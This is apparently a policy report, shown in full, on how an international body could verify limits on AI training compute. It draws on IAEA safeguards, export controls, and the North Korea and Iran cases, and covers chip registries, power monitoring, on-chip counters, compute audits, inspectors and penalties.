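The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule reduced dozens of countries to second-class status. The rule put Poland and Portugal in the middle group, although both belong to NATO and the EU, and so divided the EU's single market in two. Nvidia had also lobbied against the rule.

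Such ceilings would do little to enforce a low limit on training. A country with 50,000 H100s could complete a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Even the 1,700 chips in the licence-free order could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 days. An export ceiling strict enough to prevent that would leave a country with a few hundred chips, too few for its hospitals and universities. Ceilings could still stop a country from building up a huge stock before inspections started, but after that the body would need to watch how buyers used their chips.

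An international body could at least classify countries more fairly. Countries that admitted inspectors and declared all their large clusters could buy chips freely, those still building a regulator could buy up to a ceiling, and those that refused inspection could buy none. A government could then move up by meeting these conditions, whereas Switzerland could do little to change its place on an American list.

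### What restraint buys

States that gave up nuclear weapons under the NPT wanted access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article III.3 adds that safeguards must not hamper economic or technological development. But no member has to sell a particular reactor to a particular country, and suppliers have always treated enrichment technology as an exception.

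The IAEA delivers part of the bargain through its technical cooperation programme, which helps about 150 countries and territories use nuclear techniques for cancer treatment, crop breeding, water management and similar purposes. The programme's main fund aims to raise a little under €100 million a year in voluntary contributions. The Board can withhold help, as it did in 2007 when it suspended 22 of the agency's 55 projects involving Iran. Countries outside the NPT can also receive help, as Pakistan has for decades. The programme gives poorer countries a reason to value the agency, but it is too small to determine whether a government wants a bomb.

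The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is meant to reassure countries that buy reactor fuel abroad and worry that a supplier will cut them off for political reasons. Such a country may decide to enrich its own uranium, which would also bring it closer to a bomb. Since 2019 the IAEA has owned 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, enough to fill the core of one large reactor. Donors provided $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation backed by the investor Warren Buffett.

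A member can buy low-enriched uranium from the IAEA's bank at the market price if its normal supply has failed for non-commercial reasons, it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the agency has found no diversion of nuclear material. It does not have to give up the right to enrich uranium. Several developing countries had feared that they would have to, and the Board approved the bank in 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. No country had drawn on the bank by 2025. It may still have reassured countries that never needed it, but it is hard to name one that gave up enrichment because of it.

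One advantage of sharing compute rather than uranium is that a cloud company can end a customer's access within minutes, whereas a supplier can't take back a reactor core. Members of a compute agreement could therefore receive computing hours in place of chips. India already runs a national version, offering researchers and start-ups access to more than 38,000 chips at a subsidised rate of less than a dollar an hour. In February 2026 António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries with AI. At $30,000 per chip, that would buy 100,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff.

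A compute bank modelled on the IAEA's uranium bank in Kazakhstan could hold 10,000 H100-equivalents in a neutral country and sell time to members whose supplier had cut them off for political reasons. It would need strict rules, because those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. The bank could limit customers to running existing models and to small training jobs. It would also have to convince customers that the host country was not reading their data.

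Baker suggests a different reward: states that accept restrictions would gain the right to use the most advanced AI systems and get help applying them to public services. The leading countries would give up little by offering this, but it may also be worth little to other states. In 1968 a country could not buy a reactor without some government's permission, while today anyone in most countries can subscribe to a leading AI model. Access can reward restraint only if states outside the agreement have less access, and companies that want foreign customers would resist limiting it.

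### Are suppliers unfair?

Developing countries have long complained that the Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps technology from them and makes its decisions in private. Reitmann replies that two UN reviews in 2022 contained no evidence that export controls unnecessarily hinder peaceful trade. That year, all export controls combined covered 2% of the EU's exports and blocked 0.04%. The group says that almost all refusals under its guidelines involved countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

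Those figures make the controls look less restrictive than they are. If officials refuse 0.04% of all exports and controls cover 2%, they refuse about one in 50 of the sales they examine. The figures also leave out companies that never apply because they expect a refusal. Still, there is little sign that nuclear controls have kept ordinary technology from countries that accept full safeguards.

Buyers would have a stronger complaint about export controls on chips than on nuclear equipment, because a reactor pump has one main use, while the same AI chips can train a forbidden model, translate court records or forecast floods. The American framework of 2025 would have limited chip exports to dozens of countries that had not been accused of wrongdoing. A fair system would need to give buyers written reasons for refusals, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, none of which the Nuclear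 Suppliers Group offers.

The whole export system may also not need to be international. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and several partners, assessed nine areas of AI policy against four reasons to cooperate: harm that crosses borders, companies moving to escape rules, governments with unequal capacity, and the need for systems to work together. It found strong benefits in international oversight of compute providers, but "lower or mixed" benefits for chip distribution.

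The comparison was not about a worldwide compute limit, which would create a stronger reason to coordinate sales. Its result still fits the nuclear experience, in which governments have accepted international inspectors but kept licensing to themselves. An oversight body could set the conditions for buying chips and report whether each country met them, while exporting governments would approve or refuse each sale.

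The oversight body would need suppliers' records of refused exports, which the IAEA has long wanted but never been able to obtain. A series of rejected orders can reveal a secret programme. According to Reitmann, the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have not agreed to hand over these records, partly because they contain commercial secrets, and political tensions have led the members to share less even with each other. A chip agreement should require refusals to be reported to the oversight body from the start. If a buyer in one country failed to get 5,000 chips from an American supplier and then ordered 500 each from ten others, only an organisation that saw all the applications would notice.

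## Would counting chips be enough to limit AI training?

A perfect registry would show where every AI chip is and who owns it, but not what the chip is computing. Suppose two data centres each have 3,200 H100-equivalents. One runs a chatbot all year. The other spends ten days training a model with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI drafts, and then runs a chatbot for the rest of the year. The registry would not show which data centre had trained the model.

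The same chips could also forecast the weather or simulate how a drug binds to a protein. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster may even serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes a large gap between locating a data centre and determining how its owner uses it. To establish that use, inspectors would have to confirm that the owner's declared work took place as described and that it accounts for all the site's computing.

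The IAEA has long experience with a similar problem, because the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb.

### How the IAEA checks what a plant is doing

Most reactor fuel contains 3 to 5% uranium-235, and weapons usually need about 90%. Counting centrifuges doesn't reveal whether a plant is producing fuel or weapons material, so inspectors measure the product and check how the pipes connect the machines. Enrichment also leaves particles that inspectors can collect afterwards by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths. Laboratories can determine the enrichment of a single microscopic particle from these cloths. In January 2023, samples from Iran's Fordow plant contained particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared a level of 60%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations.

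Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* That is a little over two per facility, so the agency relies heavily on equipment it leaves behind. Using a database of 33 arms control treaties, the paper also finds that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

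Analysts in Vienna also compare satellite images with the site plans that states submit. An image can show a new building or a buried hall, but rarely what is inside.

The IAEA's access is limited even where it has inspectors. Routine visits cover only agreed points. The agency can ask for a special inspection to go beyond them, but it has done so only twice under comprehensive safeguards agreements. The first was in Romania in 1992, at the new government's request, and the second was during the 1993 dispute with North Korea. Where the Additional Protocol applies, inspectors already at a site can ask to see another building there at two hours' notice, but the state may cover sensitive equipment first.

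How much access is enough is partly a political question. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley observes that neither figure came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

### What an exile group knew about Natanz

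In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, revealed two secret nuclear sites in Iran at a press conference in Washington. It described the one at Natanz as a factory for reactor fuel. That December an American research institute published satellite images and concluded that Natanz was an enrichment plant. IAEA inspectors first visited in February 2003 and found a pilot plant with more than a hundred centrifuges installed, and underground halls meant for about 50,000.

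Under the old 180-day deadline, Iran could argue that it did not yet have to declare the plant. But it had also told the agency that it had not enriched any uranium. Cloth samples from Natanz and from a workshop in Tehran contained enriched particles, and in October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at the workshop. The exiles had told the inspectors where to look, and the inspectors then found evidence that other governments could accept. The agency could not have relied on the exiles alone, since it never confirmed several of their later claims.

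The IAEA has no spies and learns of many suspect sites from national intelligence agencies. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker finds that inspections under comprehensive safeguards agreements repeatedly missed undeclared plants, especially before the 1990s. He knew of no major failure in states that had also accepted the Additional Protocol.

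A compute body would need outside information too. Baker and colleagues propose six independent layers of verification, and three of them rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need little new technology, so governments could set them up soon. Their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

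A tip about compute would also go out of date faster than one about a nuclear site. Natanz took years to build, so six-month-old information about it was still useful in 2002. A training run may last 90 days, and someone can copy the finished model within hours. Daley argues that a system provides information but no warning if it detects a forbidden run only after the model exists.

### Twenty-four IAEA tools

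In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) listed 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to evaluate states. She grouped them by source: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and what comes from elsewhere, such as the press or other governments. For each tool, she looked for a counterpart in compute and in model development. She asked how hard the counterpart would be to build, whether several governments would have to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start.

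She works through three tools in detail.

| IAEA tool | Counterpart for AI | Krawec's rating of feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | A public database of news, company announcements, research papers and leaks | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Developers publish extra information, such as summaries of their compute use | Medium |
| Physical inventory listing | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

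The IAEA's open-source database searches the web for keywords about nuclear technology and adds new items twice a day. Software tags each item by country and plant, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries for their assigned countries. Researchers could build an AI version without asking any government or company for permission, which is why Krawec rates it highly.

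Public sources already reveal a good deal about compute. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched just 15% to particular buildings, though it looked only for large sites.

Hardware lists get a low rating because no organisation can require them. A compute treaty would remove that obstacle, so the rating reflects the politics of 2026 more than the tool itself. However, none of the three tools would show what the chips had computed. A news database can reveal a new data centre and an inventory can list its contents, but the records would look the same whether the chips had been used for a forbidden training run or a year of customer service.

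Krawec notes that many of the IAEA's other tools depend on measuring nuclear material. These tools are the hardest to replace. Cloth samples have no equivalent in a data centre, because a chip constantly overwrites its memory and keeps no trace of old calculations. A body overseeing compute would have to collect evidence while the chips were running, or require the operator to preserve it.

### Inspectors and workload records

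*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from usable now to speculative. The ratings are one engineer's reading of the published research, and he took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

| Method | What it can show or do | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre inspection | Show the chips, cables and records present on the day | Usable now |
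| Workload records at cloud companies | Show who used which chips and for how long | Usable now, but only within each company |
| Power monitoring | Show how hard a site is working | Usable now for rough detection; identifying AI training needs more engineering |
| On-chip metering | Count the operations each chip performs | Needs research and development |
| Offline licences built into hardware | Stop or slow a chip that has used up its allowance | Need research and development |

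Inspectors can count chips and see how the cables connect them. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, while much smaller groups of chips can answer customers' questions. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would therefore let its technical body restrict the speed of connections between chips, so that a site could run existing models but not train large new ones. Inspectors could confirm the restriction by looking at the equipment, without seeing any code.

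Visits are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous coverage, so the body would also need the operator's records. Cloud companies already log which chips a customer used, for how long, and how much data moved between them, because they need this for billing. Software can use these records to classify the work. In one test that Ansari cites, it identified AI training correctly 95% of the time across ten model designs, though the operator in that test had no reason to mislead anyone.

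An inspector could test the records by repeating part of the work. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals during training, along with the code and a list of the data it used. The inspector picks some intervals at random, reruns each from the copy saved at its start, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. A 90-day run with hourly copies contains 2,160 intervals, and rerunning 20 of them takes less than 1% of the original compute. The method still needs research, partly because the same calculation can give slightly different results each time.

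Neither an American nor a Chinese developer would send its model to the other country for this test. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests running the comparison in a data centre that both sides have checked and that would keep the contents private.

Rerunning a declared job doesn't prove that the operator declared every job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the link between a data centre and the outside world. The device would record timestamped hashes of all the traffic on that link. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic.

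Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals and found that seven include on-site inspectors but only three include rerunning declared work. By their count, the Pause Button paper includes inspectors, cameras and short-notice inspections, but neither reruns nor external measurements of power or network traffic. It would need to add one of these, or working on-chip counters, before its registry could support a limit on training.

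### What an electricity meter can show

During training, chips calculate at high power and then pause to exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second in large runs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses this cycle to recognise training from a meter on a site's main supply.

The rhythm drifts because one slow or overheated chip delays all the others, so a search for one fixed frequency loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency drifts. Their meter needs to take only two readings a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

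A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false alarm rate would mean about three a day at each site. With 100 sites, the body would have to look into nearly 300 a day. It could apply a stricter standard by judging a whole day's readings together. If one site in a thousand gave a false alarm each day, 100 sites would produce one every ten days, which a small office could handle.

These results all come from simulated power data, since the team had no measurements from a real facility. Other computing work with a similar power cycle can also set off the detector. Ansari warned in April 2026 that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from climate models or financial calculations, and that nobody had published a false-alarm rate. Kimpson's team has now estimated a false-alarm rate for ordinary AI services, but not for the full range of scientific computing. Measurements closer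 to the chip have worked on real hardware. In an experiment that Kimpson and colleagues cite, a probe around a chip's power cable distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy.

Metered electricity use also puts an upper limit on how much computing a site could have done. Suppose each H100, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.25 kilowatts. At 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 0.9 gigawatt-hours, and a run of 10²⁶ takes about 87. A site with such chips that used 50 gigawatt-hours in a quarter could not have completed the larger run in that time, whatever its records contain, but it could have completed more than 50 of the smaller ones. Electricity accounts, like chip accounts, are therefore much more useful for a high compute limit than for a low one.

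### Counters and licences inside the chip

The most direct evidence would come from a counter on each chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and data transfers, which engineers use to find faults. Ansari considers these the cheapest but least secure starting point, because their designers did not intend them to withstand a dishonest owner.

A stronger design puts a separate processor between the AI chip and the rest of the computer, inside a case that detects tampering. This processor would monitor everything going in and out of the chip, count operations and block work that breaks the rules. Nobody has shown how much it would slow the chip down.

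*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (James Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a piece of essential circuitry and shuts it down when the block's allowance runs out. According to Ansari, a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. That is a small addition, but designing and making a new chip takes years.

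Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work began at the start of 2027, the counters could be ready to support a treaty sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, the body would depend on inspectors, records and external meters.

Offline licences that can resist a determined government have the same timetable. They also raise the question of who can refuse to renew one. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let the licensing authority deny more compute because of current risk levels, even if the owner has broken no rule. That would give the authority power over hospitals and banks as well as AI developers, and few governments would leave that power to a single foreign body. Petrie's design could require several independent bodies to approve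 each new allowance for a chip. Nobody has settled what would happen to the chips if those bodies disagreed.

A licence that counts operations would not by itself enforce a limit on training. A chip needs an allowance of about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP to serve customers for 90 days. If 320 chips with that allowance trained one model together, they would reach about 10²⁴ FLOP without any chip exceeding its licence. The counter must also record which chips are working together and on what, or the authority must also limit the connections between chips.

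Ansari argues that these devices should meet the IAEA's standard, under which equipment must reveal tampering but need not make it impossible. That standard suits a counter, which supplies evidence, but is too weak for a licence meant to stop a forbidden run, because finding a broken seal a month later would be too late to stop it.

### Auditing how companies divide their compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on 17 November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed checking how much of an AI company's compute goes into making its models more capable, without capping any single training run. Their plan builds on AI Futures Project's August proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, which would regulate how companies allocate their compute and recommends moving from American to international rules as early as possible.

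Each company would log every job with the type of chip, the hours used, the person or program that started it, and in most cases the model and data involved. It would then convert the hours to a common unit and sort them into categories, using software and human reviewers. In one example, 64% of the compute goes to research on new capabilities, 19% goes to customers, and 7% is idle. The rest is split among safety filters, other research, and customer use that later feeds into training.

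The company would publish these shares of compute, perhaps every two weeks, and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. Under an agreement to slow down, the share for capabilities might fall to 20%, and much of the freed compute could serve customers. Companies would keep earning money from their chips, which makes the plan easier to accept than a production quota.

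Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown. With additional measures, they argue, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to misreport. That is the authors' own estimate for a system that does not yet exist. If it means 6% of total compute, a company with a million H100-equivalents would have an uncertainty equal to 60,000 chips. At 40% utilization, those chips could perform

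60,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.2 million ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

in two weeks, or 29 times the MIRI ceiling. An error of 6% would be acceptable for confirming that a company had cut its capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%. It would be useless for proving that the company had not trained one forbidden model.

Applying the categories also takes more judgement than counting operations. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities work. An experiment that makes a model more reliable may make it both safer and more useful, and they would count it as capabilities research. American and Chinese auditors could reach different totals from the same log.

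### Compute that a limit on one run would miss

A limit on a single training run assumes that capability comes mainly from one large calculation in one place, and either part of that assumption could be wrong. Developers can train one model across several sites, and may choose to, for example because no single site has enough power. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, but a limit on cluster size will become less effective as the methods improve. A limit on the total FLOP in a run would still apply if the oversight body could add up what each site reports.

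Developers also spend increasing amounts of compute after the initial training. A model can generate many attempts at a problem and learn from the successful ones, which mixes running the model with training it. Once in use, it can also work longer on each question. Under a common rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one token, or piece of a word. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and 100,000 tokens of reasoning take a hundred times as much. The longer reasoning may solve a problem that the short answer can't, without any new training.

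In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi treats this as a gap in rules that focus on training. Daley likewise considers training compute reasonable to monitor for now, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, but does not defend it as a permanent measure of capability.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues covers some of this with its lower limit on further training. Extending the limit to all use of a model would restrict ordinary customers, and inspectors would have to distinguish dangerous questions from those that are merely long. A more practical rule would require new safety tests when a developer greatly increases the compute a model may use per task. Dean and Larsen's audit would also cover part of what a run limit misses, because it counts experiments, generated data and internal use of models as well as the final training run.

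### Who would the inspectors be?

The IAEA has fewer than 300 inspectors, and its regular safeguards budget is roughly €160 million a year, about the price of 6,000 AI chips at $30,000 each. Mauricio Baker made a rough estimate that inspecting data centres would cost states about as much as nuclear inspections do, or less. But he assumed that the chips would already contain working verification features, so inspectors would mainly have to confirm that these were present and intact.

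Using people instead of that hardware would cost more. Scher and colleagues want American and Chinese inspectors on site to approve large runs. Staffing one post day and night takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness, so two posts at each of 100 data centres would need about 1,000 inspectors, more than three times as many as the IAEA has.

Pay would be a bigger problem than the number of inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of inspectors at the IAEA and at the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention at $80,000 to $130,000, while a senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear inspectors have few private employers to choose from, but AI companies would try to hire any good AI inspector. The 1,000 inspectors would cost $130 million a year at $130,000 each, or $500 million at $500,000 each.

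Most of the staff would not need to be leading researchers. Technicians can count chips, check seals and read meters, and a smaller group of specialists could examine the difficult cases. The body could borrow those specialists from universities and national AI institutes for a few years at a time. For a period after leaving, they would be banned from joining any company they had inspected. The body should not copy the chemical weapons body's seven-year limit on employment, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. The staff would need constant retraining in any case, because AI methods change so quickly.

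The compute body would find it harder than the IAEA does to guarantee secrecy. The IAEA's Statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets, and the Additional Protocol requires strict rules for protecting confidential information, but such rules don't always reassure the inspected state. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. Those inspectors worked for a separate body from the IAEA, but Chinese officials would remember the case if the compute body asked to inspect China's data centres. The stakes are also higher because a model is a file that an inspector could copy, unlike a centrifuge.

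Daley warns that even harmless-looking data, such as a series of compliance reports, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. If governments respond by sharing less, inspectors become less certain and ask for more access, which increases the fear of spying. He would design each channel so that the inspected party can check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A power meter, for example, could analyse its readings on site and report only whether it had detected training, and for how long, instead of sending out a second-by-second record.

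Some AI companies may be ready to allow much closer access than governments are. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies give independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access to their internal systems, training processes and safety practices, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes. No IAEA inspector has that much freedom inside a nuclear plant. The evaluators would come from organisations such as METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, and a company that invited them could presumably ask them to leave. Under an international limit, inspectors' right of access would have to come from a treaty.

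Treaties have placed inspectors beside sensitive sites before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States kept about thirty inspectors outside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years to check the vehicles that left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors did not need to know how the factory built its missiles. A forbidden model could leave a data centre through a cable, so the nearest equivalent would be a recording device on the network link, guarded by inspectors from both countries.

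## What could the body do if a powerful state refused or broke the rules?

Inspectors can report a forbidden training run, but somebody else has to stop it. The IAEA has the same limitation. Its disputes with North Korea and Iran have each lasted decades, although neither country is a great power. A compute limit would have to constrain two great powers, the United States and China.

### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

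Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that the state has broken its obligations, it calls on the state to correct the problem at once and reports the case to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes this process as automatic in theory, because the Statute uses the word "shall" for each step.

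In practice, governments decide when a failure is serious enough to count as non-compliance. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%, and had once separated a little plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. According to a paper from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, there had been only six cases of non-compliance up to 2022. They involved Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria, none of them a major power.

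If the state does not correct the problem, the Board may suspend or end the agency's assistance (VCDNP, 2023). It can also ask for the return of material and equipment the agency supplied. These penalties matter little to a state that receives little help. In June 1994 the Board suspended all non-medical assistance to North Korea, and North Korea left the IAEA three days later.

The IAEA cannot fine a state, block its trade or enter a building against its government's will. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but each of its five permanent members has a veto. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor. The agency's Board reported Syria to the Council in June 2011. Russia and China voted against the report, and the Council took no action.

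The NPT's members have no court or executive of their own. A review conference, such as the one scheduled for New York in April and May 2026, can criticise a member but not punish it. These conferences work by consensus, so the member can block the criticism. Russia did so in 2022, when it rejected a final document that dealt with the Ukrainian nuclear plant its forces had occupied.

### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

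North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992. Within months, inspectors' samples contradicted its account of how often it had separated plutonium. American satellite pictures also showed two sites that looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea called them military sites and refused. In March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

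The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May, 91 days after Blix's request, the Council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its safeguards agreement, but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, but did not admit the inspectors to the two sites. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded its reactor without letting the IAEA set aside the fuel rods that would have shown how long the reactor had run, which destroyed the best remaining evidence.

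Under an agreement with the United States that October, North Korea froze the reactor and its plutonium plant in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced on 10 January 2003 that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. It argued that only one day remained of the notice period it had begun in 1993.

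The Board reported North Korea again in February 2003, and the Council again imposed no penalty. North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006, and five days later the Council imposed the first UN sanctions over its nuclear programme. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored those sanctions.

The IAEA did its own work quickly. Its inspectors noticed the discrepancy within months, and the Board ruled less than two months after Blix's request. Governments caused the years of delay because they could not agree on a response. The negotiated freeze probably achieved more than the Security Council did, since North Korea separated no plutonium at its known plant while inspectors were monitoring it.

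A state that left a compute agreement would keep its chips, its factories and any model it had trained. The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, about as long as a large training run. A compute treaty would need a much longer notice period, with inspections continuing throughout.

### Iran, 2005 to 2026

In September 2005, the Board voted 22 to one, with 12 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. Exiles had revealed the plant at Natanz three years earlier, but Britain, France and Germany had wanted time to negotiate a halt to enrichment. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December.

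Iran kept enriching uranium. In August 2007 it agreed with the IAEA on a plan to settle the agency's open questions, but the agency did not issue its final assessment of possible weapons work until December 2015 (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2019). Wasil credits the sanctions with starting the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal. The deal became much weaker when the United States left it in 2018 and restored its own sanctions.

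On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, mainly over uranium traces at undeclared locations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and American aircraft struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA (2025) had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. UN sanctions returned that September. Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

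The Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). China, Russia and Niger voted against. The referral imposes no further sanctions, and China or Russia could veto any that others propose. Iran replied that it had not broken its obligations and that inspectors could not reach the sites because of the attacks.

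In October the Director General, Rafael Grossi, urged Iran at a Security Council meeting to grant immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In mid-November an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

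Before the June 2025 attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency's time limit for detecting a loss of such material is one month, but by November 2026 the agency had not been able to check it for 17 months.

The bombing may have set Iran's programme back, since Grossi saw no sign in October that Iran was rebuilding the damaged sites. But it also left the agency unable to say where the uranium was. An attack on a data centre would carry the same risk. If somebody had already copied the model, the attack would destroy the chips and the records but not the copy.

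### Penalties on a 90-day clock

| Board finding | First UN sanctions afterwards | Delay | 90-day training runs that would fit into the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1 April 1993 | 14 October 2006 | 13½ years | 54 |
| Iran, 24 September 2005 | 23 December 2006 | 15 months | 5 |
| Iran, 12 June 2025 | 28 September 2025 | 108 days | 1 |

Even the IAEA Board's regular meeting schedule is too slow for overseeing compute limits. The Board usually goes more than three months between its November and March meetings, though it can hold special sessions.

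The sanctions of 2025 came quickly because governments had agreed on them ten years earlier. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the nuclear deal, a party to the deal could complain that Iran was seriously breaking it. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto a resolution to do so. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, as they normally would have, although they and Iran dispute the legality of the process.

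Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, suggested a more general version in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. The Security Council would adopt resolutions in advance that named no country and took effect whenever the IAEA reported a state for non-compliance. States in good standing would not be affected, so they would have less reason to object.

A compute treaty could work the same way. For example, if a site kept inspectors out for 72 hours, penalties would begin automatically unless the council voted to suspend them. The FRONTIER Act, an American bill introduced in July 2026, would give developers the same amount of time to report critical safety incidents, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*.

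On a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the rule would catch a run of 10²⁶ FLOP when it was a tenth complete. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would finish on the first day, before the rule could catch it, so enforcing the lower limit would still depend on licences issued in advance.

The United States could accept automatic sanctions in 2015 because they were aimed at Iran. Both the United States and China would be much less willing to accept automatic sanctions against themselves.

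### What would the penalties do?

**Cutting off chips** would hurt a country that wanted to lead in AI. If the rest of the world's stock of chips kept doubling every seven months, it would grow 3.3-fold in a year. A country that could neither buy nor make chips would then have less than a third of its former capacity relative to everyone else's. But it could still finish any training run already under way. The penalty would also lose most of its force if production quotas held the world's stock steady, because the country would fall behind only as its chips wore out.

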